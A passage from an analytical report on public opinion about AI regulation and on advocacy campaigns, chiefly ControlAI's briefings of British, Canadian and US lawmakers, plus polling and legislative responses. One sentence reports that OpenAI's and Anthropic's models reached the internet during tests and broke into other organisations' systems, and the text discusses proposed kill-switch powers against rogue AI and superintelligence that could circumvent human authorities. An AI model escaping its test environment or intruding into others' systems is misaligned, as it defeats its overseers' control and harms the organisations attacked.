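Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and some issues drew much larger shares than the 56%. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). The CBS and NBC figures probably come from the same interviews, because NBC conducted its exit poll jointly with other news organisations, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

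When the pollsters asked for the single most important issue, 39% of voters chose the economy, 33% the state of democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (Adevărul, 2026) notes that voters had to choose from those six options. AI was not on the list, so the poll can't show where it would have ranked. Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash against Republicans. He wants strong AI laws, so he has no obvious reason to play the issue down, but his estimate is still a guess.

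The AP-NORC poll has a similar weakness, because it didn't make respondents choose between priorities. Most adults rated human control of AI as highly important, and most said the same of growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which is the administration's main argument against slowing down. An advocate could reasonably tell a member that the China argument is less popular with the public than debate in Washington suggests, although it appeals more to Republicans.

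In the Verasight survey, demand for regulation was highest among primary voters, at 71%, compared with 59% of general-election voters and 50% of non-voters. These figures appear to refer to significant regulation, since 91% of the whole sample wanted at least some. The result should interest members in safe seats, whose main electoral danger is a primary. Younger adults were also more worried than older ones in the AP-NORC poll, and Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Young adults are less useful to an advocate than primary voters because they vote at lower rates.

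### Data centres, jobs, children and catastrophe

Opposition to data centres is the most visible form of public hostility to AI. In the exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for a wider fear of being replaced by AI and for anger about energy prices and powerful technology companies. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, which gives his view some support.

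People who oppose data centres mostly give local reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) likewise connects the issue to the cost of living. Someone who opposes a data centre because of the water it uses might be satisfied if the company built it in another county, but moving it wouldn't reduce the risks from the models it runs.

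The parties' standing also differs between AI data centres and AI in general. A Hart Research exit poll for Climate Power, a climate campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). A month earlier, AP-NORC had found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

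Job loss is one of the most common worries about AI. Verasight found that 78% of voters expected AI to raise unemployment, and in the AP-NORC poll about as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Fewer people feared for their own jobs, at least in November 2025, when Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reported that 58% of 1,005 registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created within five years, but only 12% of those in work were extremely concerned about losing their own.

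Voters agree most about child safety. In an Institute for Family Studies poll, 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters wanted Congress to put it ahead of the technology industry's growth. Few people would tell a pollster the opposite, so the result mainly shows that politicians in either party can safely take up the subject. This matters to AI safety advocates because one bill can cover both child safety and catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* describes a Republican proposal that would have required large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic risks and protecting children.

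It is harder to tell how many people worry about catastrophe in particular. "Human control" is the closest match in the AP-NORC poll, but it could mean having a person who can overrule a loan decision as well as a defence against a system that escapes its developer. Many people also hold several of these fears at once, and a poll that allowed one answer would record only the main one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his chief concern was self-driving trucks taking his job, then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to kill everyone.

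### Testing the messages

Randomised experiments can show more than polls about which argument works. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms.

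This counters a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as biased software. It also suggests that advocates can talk about catastrophe without losing people who became interested in AI out of concern for jobs or children. The experiments provide less evidence about whether those people would then act.

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, thinks the catastrophe message can backfire. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, published in The Contrarian, it describes two common ways of thinking about AI, as a coming utopia or as an unavoidable apocalypse. Both make the outcome seem inevitable, and people who think nothing can stop AI have little reason to demand a law. Its examples include two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego and Chris Van Hollen, who said Congress is too slow to keep up. The institute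 recommends describing AI as a product that people design, sell and operate, and that lawmakers can therefore regulate. It also objects to calling AI systems "agents" with motives. That objection is harder for safety advocates to accept, because many of them fear systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

The two findings are compatible if alarm increases concern without increasing willingness to act, as happened with Levine and Kline's climate emails. A message about catastrophe may therefore need to include a specific, believable remedy. Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the rallying cry after a serious incident. Whether or not a ban is good policy, the slogan at least implies that people can stop the technology.

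### What officials think, and what they think voters want

Surveys of officials are much rarer than surveys of voters, partly because members of Congress and their aides seldom answer questionnaires. Some of the best evidence on AI comes from local government. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Democrats consistently favoured regulation more, but Republican support grew to a majority between the two surveys. City and county officials don't vote on frontier AI bills, and the Congress that meets in January will face AI that has had three more years of fast progress. Even so, many legislative assistants in Congress probably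 feel unprepared too.

Officials also misjudge what voters want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate support for various policies in their districts, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion (*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, 2018). Politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. One possible reason is that Republican citizens had been contacting legislators more often, especially Republican legislators.

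Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found similar errors in Washington. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, they surveyed about a hundred senior congressional aides on five issues, including gun background checks and limits on carbon emissions. Aides tended to assume that constituents shared their own views, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged constituents' views more. It is unclear which causes which, since aides who already misread their district may also prefer to hear from those groups.

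Neither study covered AI. If members make the same mistake about it, they will underestimate support for regulation, because opposing regulation is usually the conservative position. But AI divides the parties less clearly than guns or carbon do, and after an election in which candidates campaigned against data centres, some members may overestimate how much voters care. Aides who think the danger from AI is science fiction may assume that their constituents agree.

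Local polling could correct these errors. A member can dismiss a national figure by saying that the district is different. A survey of 400 people in the district has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to confirm a majority as large as AP-NORC's 64%. Butler and Nickerson's trial in New Mexico suggests that such results can affect votes. However, when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) invited 2,346 state legislators to look at opinion data for their own districts online, only 11% did, and those who looked became no better at estimating local opinion. Rather than send a link, an advocate would probably do better to bring a single result to a meeting shortly before a relevant vote, as the New Mexico researchers did with a spending proposal already under debate.

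### Does Congress follow public attention?

Public discussion may influence what legislators talk about even when they misread the polls. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied this using about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used software to sort them by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then used statistical models to test whether changes in public attention to these topics helped predict later changes in Congress's attention.

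Public discussion of AI in general and of its economic side led Congress to discuss those topics more. No other relationship among the public, the press and Congress was as strong. But public discussion of AI ethics did not lead Congress to discuss ethics more, contrary to the idea that officials listen to the public especially on moral questions.

Schiff cautions that this method can only suggest cause, because something else, such as a company's announcement, might attract the public's attention first and Congress's soon afterwards. The result on ethics may also have another explanation. Ethics featured in 28% of Congress's tweets about AI but only 5% of the public's, so members may have picked up the subject from experts and campaign groups before most people discussed it. Congress also posted only about eleven such tweets a month, which makes a modest influence hard to detect.

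The ethics category covered bias, transparency, human rights and safety together, at a time when few people outside the field discussed losing control of AI. Schiff notes that safety has since become a prominent theme of its own. The study's finding that economic concerns pass from the public to Congress more easily than ethical ones may hold up better, and would favour campaigns about jobs. But the study measured tweets, and members who tweet about AI do not necessarily cosponsor bills on it.

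### Would voters reward a vote?

Legislators deciding how to vote on a bill want to know how their vote will affect their support at the next election, and some pollsters ask voters this directly. In December 2025, Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said that backing a bill to block state AI laws would make a Democratic member of Congress less attractive. About 15% of each group said it would make the member more attractive.

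Answers like these exaggerate the danger to the member, because the pollster has just told people about the vote and nothing else. In a real election, voters first have to hear about the vote, then care enough to stay home or choose a candidate they otherwise like less. Suppose one in ten of the disapproving Democrats hears about the vote and one in twenty of those acts on it. The member then loses about 0.3% of Democratic voters. If an advertising campaign raises the share who hear about it to half, the loss is about 1.5%, enough to matter in a close race. These rates are invented, and no opinion poll can measure the real ones.

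It is unclear whether opposition to data centres changed votes in the midterms. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, opponents of data centres preferred the local Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and some of that association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidates' position on data centres.

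Legislators may still respond to the threat of losing votes over AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's election spending, according to NDTV Profit. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that 81% of Americans think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI and called for a pause in advanced development, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. In Transformer's election series, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responds to the same public worries by proposing safeguards that would still let America move fast. Both can claim to be listening to voters, because people can support regulating AI without having chosen between a pause, an audit and a rule about chatbots.

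## What campaigns that briefed lawmakers achieved

Advocates have to ask legislators to act, usually one at a time, even when polls are favourable. ControlAI's campaign in the UK is the best-documented example in AI safety. The group began with no contacts in Parliament, and by May 2026 it had persuaded 125 politicians to sign a statement on the danger of superintelligence. Most of the figures about the campaign come from ControlAI or from people close to it.

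### Briefing British politicians

Leticia García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she held more than 150 meetings for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings. The politician attended 126 of those, and staff alone attended the rest. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. Most of the others sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

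The campaign has five steps: unsolicited contact, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but that was slow, and writing to everyone worked better than expected. García Martínez's earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, suggests why. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Around 80–85% of the politicians knew AI only slightly, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks, and one staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

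A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. The adviser opens with a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which AI scientists and the heads of leading companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and lets the politician read the names. If the adviser opened with a bare claim that AI could wipe out humanity, the politician would expect the adviser, who is not a scientist, to prove it. Some politicians answer that company heads exaggerate to attract investment. The adviser then mentions people without that motive, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same. In Potters and van Winden's terms, their message was costly to send. The adviser waits until after this to explain that developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so even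 they can't fully explain what the systems do.

The adviser then asks for a signature. Signatories of the UK statement note the 2023 warning about extinction. They welcome specialised AI for science and medicine, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They urge the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians had signed it by February 2026.

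According to a forum post by lgonza and a co-author, about 48.5% of politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting had signed by 5 May 2026. A year earlier, the share was one in three. If the first 70 briefings produced about 23 signatures, about six in ten of the later ones must have succeeded, unless some politicians who had refused early on changed their minds.

Briefings do not account for all the signatures. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by then. Even if each had been a first briefing of a different politician, a rate of 48.5% would produce only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so politicians apparently signed by email or before their meeting began. Some may have followed a colleague whom ControlAI had briefed, so the briefings may have contributed indirectly.

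García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. The total then rose steadily with the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. This resembles the cue-taking that Zelizer measured among office-mates. But García Martínez's description of a message spreading "faster and faster" does not fit the later count of signatures. ControlAI passed 100 signatures in about December 2025, roughly a year after it began systematic briefings. It averaged about eight a month over that period and about five a month over the next five months. The team may have moved its effort to debates and amendments, or it may already have reached most of the politicians who were easiest to persuade.

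### From signatures to amendments

In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one about an international moratorium. Peers repeatedly asked ministers whether they would consider a ban. Ministers have to state a position in such debates, but they don't have to change it.

The first attempt to change the law came on 18 March, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, NC12, which would have let ministers acquire "last-resort" powers to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Before using them, ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. They would have had to report to Parliament within seven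 days, and operators could have challenged them in the High Court. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for emergencies. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government did not endorse it. The Commons had not considered it by early June, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. MPs debated it on 16 June, grouped with more than a dozen other new clauses. The opening speeches in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) are mostly about retailers,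 foreign cloud providers and Chinese components.

NC12 evidently did not get into the bill, since in September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government has rejected a kill switch, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that one could work only with international agreement. A British shutdown power would do little about a system that a company trains and runs abroad.

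Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of superintelligence. The bill defines it as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that ministers would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help someone build such a system. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

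The government declined. It left the bill on the timetable for a second reading on 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to become law without ministers' support. Still, the letter shows that a good number of experienced politicians will publicly support a ban, a much bigger commitment than supporting regulation in general.

In October ministers proposed their own clause for the cyber security bill, which would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). By then ControlAI had spent nearly two years telling politicians that the most powerful systems needed binding rules. But the clause also came after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Nobody outside government can tell how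 much the campaign and the incidents each contributed. On Kingdon's account both could have mattered, since the incidents made the problem obvious and the campaign had already prepared some politicians to understand it.

### Canada and the United States

In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza. Andrea Miotti (2026), the group's founder, says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Miotti and people from several organisations with similar views testified. The hearings put the advocates' case on the public record, but committees do not necessarily agree with the witnesses they invite. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across all its countries, including some in Germany, where it also had one employee.

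With little more than one full-time employee in the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. It later reported a total of more than 100 briefings for members and staff, and says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. Nine in ten of García Martínez's first briefings included the politician, but in Washington the group met a member at no more than about one office in five. An aide can't sign a statement for a member, so the British conversion rate is a poor guide to what the same number of meetings would achieve in Congress.

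ControlAI asks American legislators for a global ban on superintelligence. It does not support policies that leave the extinction risk untouched, and gives a moratorium on data centres as an example. This keeps its message consistent but separates it from the most visible popular opposition to AI.

### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and still belong to, and ControlAI commented on a draft. Torchbearer Community also lists 140,000 messages to lawmakers as joint work with ControlAI. The writers declare this conflict of interest and invite criticism, but their information about ControlAI comes from ControlAI's own website, annual report and staff.

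They measured how many politicians each campaign recruited per year, and how many per full-time employee working on Parliament. The table calculates both from the totals and staffing estimates in their post. It leaves out Greenpeace's Climate Vote, which recruited voters, and a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, which recruited local councillors.

| Campaign | Main method | Politicians recruited | Per year | Per year for each employee working on Parliament |
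|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Briefings | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | Mass letter-writing | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Pressure from constituents | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters by MPs | About 50 in 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
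| Conservative Environment Network | Network of MPs | 130 at its peak, after 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, on international development | Running parliamentary groups | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI was clearly fast for its size, but its rank depends on uncertain staff numbers and dates. Zero Hour may have recruited more politicians per employee if it had one person working on Parliament, or fewer if it had two. If ControlAI's briefings began in September 2024, as García Martínez says, its rate falls to 75 politicians a year, below that of the People's Pledge. Its three parliamentary advisers also had help from colleagues who dealt with the press and built the email tools. Counting all 9 to 15 employees, ControlAI recruited 6 to 10 politicians per person per year, compared with about 15 to 22 for the People's Pledge.

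The writers reply that ControlAI lacked its rivals' advantages. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI had no insiders or celebrities, and hardly any politician had discussed extinction from AI. However, a YouGov poll for the group in January 2025 had shown some latent public support.

ControlAI's conversion rate also depends on who agreed to meet it. The 125 signatories were about 8.9% of the members of the legislatures concerned, which implies about 1,400 members in all, and at most about one in nine of them had a briefing. Politicians who accept an invitation to hear about the dangers of AI are probably more receptive than those who ignore it, so ControlAI could not expect half of the rest to sign.

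It is also hard to say how much political risk a politician takes by signing. The writers rate ControlAI's request as demanding because the subject is technical and the wording alarming. But the statement attributes the warning about extinction to experts, and its signatories ask the government to do something it had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. Joining an informal parliamentary group carries even less risk, and supporting a specific ban probably carries more. A count of signatures doesn't reflect these differences.

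The comparison also leaves out whether each campaign changed the law. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge helped bring about the referendum on EU membership. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI, but its bill has not become law. Campaigns can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election. ControlAI has some protection against this because its supporters come from several parties. However, most of them are backbenchers, while AI companies have concentrated on the ministers who control most of the legislative timetable.

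The writers conclude that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective places for a donor worried about extinction. Their evidence is not enough to support that conclusion, because they compare staff numbers without giving budgets and do not estimate how much a signature reduces the risk. They acknowledge that signatures are not the same as policy, and that some of the politicians might have reached similar views without a briefing. It is unlikely that 125 politicians would have endorsed this wording if nobody had asked them, but it is harder to tell whether their support will change what the government does.

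### Washington, 2023 to 2025

In Akash and hath's dialogue, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash Wasil describes an earlier attempt in the United States. Wasil worked for the Center for AI Safety and had little policy experience. Before going to Washington, he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most were unsure about the idea, and one prominent person told him not to go. In May and June 2023, he emailed technology staff across Congress and got 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who are more junior.

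Wasil had expected ridicule, but staffers were curious. ChatGPT was about six months old, and they were eager to have basic questions answered. Many accepted that AI might threaten human survival but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that someone else would. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing a bill or helping to lead someone else's. Two members of Congress met him through their staff. He counted only about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. That is 6–8% of his meetings, far below ControlAI's conversion rate, but an ally who will work on a bill is much more valuable than a signature.

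A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 objected that Wasil never mentioned committees or their chairs. The commenter thought that a small minority of members hold most of the power, and that the least powerful are the easiest to meet because their offices exist partly to make visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important, and replied that a bill needs a favourable chair and a committee member willing to champion it. The criticism is strong, given how few bills a chair takes up. Wasil had emailed widely and met whoever answered, so his sample probably overrepresented offices with time to spare, though he did learn whom to approach next.

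He introduced several of these contacts to Thomas Larsen, who was founding the Center for AI Policy, and helped with its first draft legislation. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* is an early conversation with two of its employees, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus. By then the Center had met more than 50 congressional staffers and was drafting a model bill. In 2024 it published a version that would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get a government permit, but Congress never voted on it. The Center held its exhibition in February 2025 and closed later that year because it could not raise enough money.

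Green-Lowe, who ran the Center in its last years and writes online as Mass_Driver, thought AI safety donors had their priorities backwards. He estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate working on US policy. García Martínez quotes him describing at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and a representative who did not know that the workings of large language models are hard to interpret. Green-Lowe was short of money when he wrote this, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but his anecdotes match what both Wasil and García Martínez found.

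The Center's closure is better evidence about its fundraising than about whether its briefings worked. It asked Congress for a new licensing system when Congress was passing almost no AI laws, so it had few successes to show donors. In September 2026, little more than a year after it closed, dozens of members were looking for AI legislation to support. If Kingdon is right about preparation, the Center's staff contacts and bill text would have been most useful then.

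### Constituents and protest

ControlAI also asks the public to write to politicians. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails in Bergan's New Hampshire trial seemed far more effective, but legislators there represent far fewer people than MPs do, and the emails were about smoke in restaurants, a more familiar subject than extinction from AI. lgonza's estimate also doesn't count emails that only made an MP more willing to accept a briefing.

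The Big Ask shows what such pressure can do on a much larger scale. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005, with the singer Thom Yorke, to demand a binding climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 64% of MPs signed a parliamentary motion. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch. Signing a motion is easy for an MP, but a minister may expect trouble from refusing a demand that most MPs have backed. Unlike AI safety groups, the campaign had up to 150 staff and worked on a problem that most people already accepted was real.

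PauseAI, which wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, combines protests with letters from volunteers. In June 2025 several dozen supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a public pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter organised by PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The complaint was specific, and politicians could support it without believing that AI could cause human extinction or wanting a pause. The letter drew attention to Google's voluntary pledge but did not make it legally binding.

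### Plain warnings or nearer harms

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy behind ControlAI's briefings, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most politicians have never heard that superintelligence might cause human extinction. He thinks AI policy groups worry too much about seeming respectable, and should make sure that everyone they meet hears about the risk. He would leave compromise until politicians know what the problem is. García Martínez gives every party the same message, and found that a politician's background affected a meeting more than party did. The reasoning is that an advocate who tailors the message will eventually be caught and lose the politician's trust.

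Other advocates start with less extreme dangers. Wasil included loss of control of AI in a longer list of threats but seldom made it his main point. He later thought he should have emphasised it more. One critic who replied to Alfour's post doubts that demanding an immediate moratorium works better than asking for support for the government's AI Security Institute and better testing, but thinks the question is still unsettled. The same critic was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning about deepfakes, because advocates who focus on current harms often slip into dishonest scaremongering. Starting with a nearer harm is honest if the advocate really cares about it, but a politician may feel misled on discovering that it was only a way to introduce the subject.

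This dispute is partly about which danger to mention first and partly about how much to ask for. ControlAI's original statement combined an alarming warning with a fairly modest request. The group called for a ban later, as politicians became more familiar with the subject. Its record is therefore good evidence that many British politicians will sign a text containing the word "extinction", but weaker evidence that a campaign should begin by demanding a ban.

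Some powerful legislators do react badly to such warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. This Democrat was a ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee. Ranking members often become chairs when their party wins a majority. The Democrats have since won one, so this reaction could keep an AI bill from getting a hearing.

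Yet dozens of other members responded to the same warnings by calling for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. The warnings seem to have pushed some members towards action and put off at least one. An anonymous remark isn't enough to tell how many others were put off, particularly among the committee leaders who matter most.

ControlAI's results could easily hide a similar reaction. Wasil and García Martínez both observe that politicians and their staff rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. Someone who leaves a briefing thinking less of the group will probably not sign, and neither will people who were busy or undecided. About half of those briefed did not sign, and the conversion rate doesn't show why.

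The two messages also differed. Coxon's warning included a date, and a listener who rejects the date may reject the rest. The statement ControlAI shows politicians calls extinction a risk without predicting when it would happen, and its signatories include Nobel laureates. A politician can sign it while thinking the chance is small. The same ranking member supported a special House committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to study the subject at length. An advocate who had asked that office to support a committee might have succeeded, with or without mentioning extinction.

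A campaign could test this by randomly choosing which politicians hear about extinction first and which hear first about a nearer danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, then making the same request of both groups. With 160 briefings split evenly and about half of the politicians signing, the signing rates would have to differ by around 16 percentage points to be statistically significant, so several campaigns might need to pool their results. They should also check whether politicians in each group agree to a second meeting, since a loss of credibility might appear there first.

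### What campaigners recommend, and what anyone has tested

ControlAI and the Washington advocates give much the same practical advice, but researchers have tested little of it on legislators.

| Practice | Experience behind it | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make a concrete ask | ControlAI's statement; many staffers asked Wasil for a draft bill | None |
| Offer a next step early | An MP interrupted García Martínez to ask what one politician could do | None |
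| Follow up | García Martínez writes repeatedly; Wasil found persistent contacts the most useful | None on briefings; extra constituent calls added nothing in Michigan |
| Admit uncertainty | García Martínez says where her expertise ends; Wasil warns against sounding alarmist | None on trust; policymakers in one experiment largely overlooked uncertainty |
| Ask for introductions | Both got meetings this way | Zelizer found that briefings also influenced office-mates |
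| Bring short printed material | ControlAI brings press articles; Wasil wished he had prepared a one-page summary sooner | Adding a page of research had no clear effect in trials by Camp and colleagues |

The advice to make a concrete request is plausible, though no trial has tested it. A politician who agrees with an advocate but is given nothing to do will probably forget the meeting, and the advocate can't reliably tell whether the politician was convinced. The right request depends on the office. A backbench MP can sign a statement or put a question to a minister, while an American legislative assistant who is already interested may want bill text. Wasil had only a policy paper of more than 20 pages and thought staff would have taken him more seriously if he had brought a short draft bill.

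Following up takes little effort, and García Martínez reports that nobody has been angry about it and that some politicians were grateful. Emails often go unanswered only because they arrived on a busy day. The Michigan trial doesn't count against following up, because its extra calls came from different constituents about a bill the legislator had already heard of. A group could easily test this by sending a third reminder to a random half of the offices that ignored the first two.

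Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that many officials won't give a caveat enough weight, so advocates may gain little from admitting uncertainty in the first meeting. García Martínez thinks it helps in the long run, because politicians hear confident claims from lobbyists all day and come to value someone who admits the limits of their knowledge. The benefit would appear when a prediction fails, but nobody has followed a group of legislators long enough to measure it.

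These recommendations are also less independent than they appear. Wasil helped set up the Center for AI Policy, García Martínez draws on Green-Lowe's essays, and all of them read and write on the same few forums. When they agree, they may have learned the same lesson separately or from one another. Wasil's account of staffers asking for draft bills is better evidence than most of the advice, because the request came from the people he was trying to persuade.

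## How legislators responded to AI events from 2022 to 2026

Even a legislative assistant who wants a draft bill needs a reason to work on it now, and news events often provide one. Four AI events drew wide attention in Congress between late 2022 and late 2026. Comparing what legislators did before and after each event gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because much else was changing at the same time. But the comparison includes the party leaders, committee chairs and presidents whom the trials left out.

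### ChatGPT and the forums of 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let millions of people see for themselves what AI could do, though it caused no disaster. At the best-known hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the most capable models should need a government licence. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system that September. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums that autumn where senators heard from company heads, academics, union leaders and critics. In May 2024, he and three colleagues published a roadmap in which they recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and left most of the rules to committees.

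Congress passed no law on frontier AI in response to these events. President Biden acted faster, issuing an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California took almost three years from ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes Amodei's plan to start with transparency and add binding rules once the evidence is stronger. It cites California's delay as a reason to doubt that stricter laws would pass in less than a year.

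Some members of Congress were alarmed before the events of 2026. At a 2025 hearing covered in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked what would happen if any country, including the United States, lost control of a superintelligence. Representative Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many on the committee.

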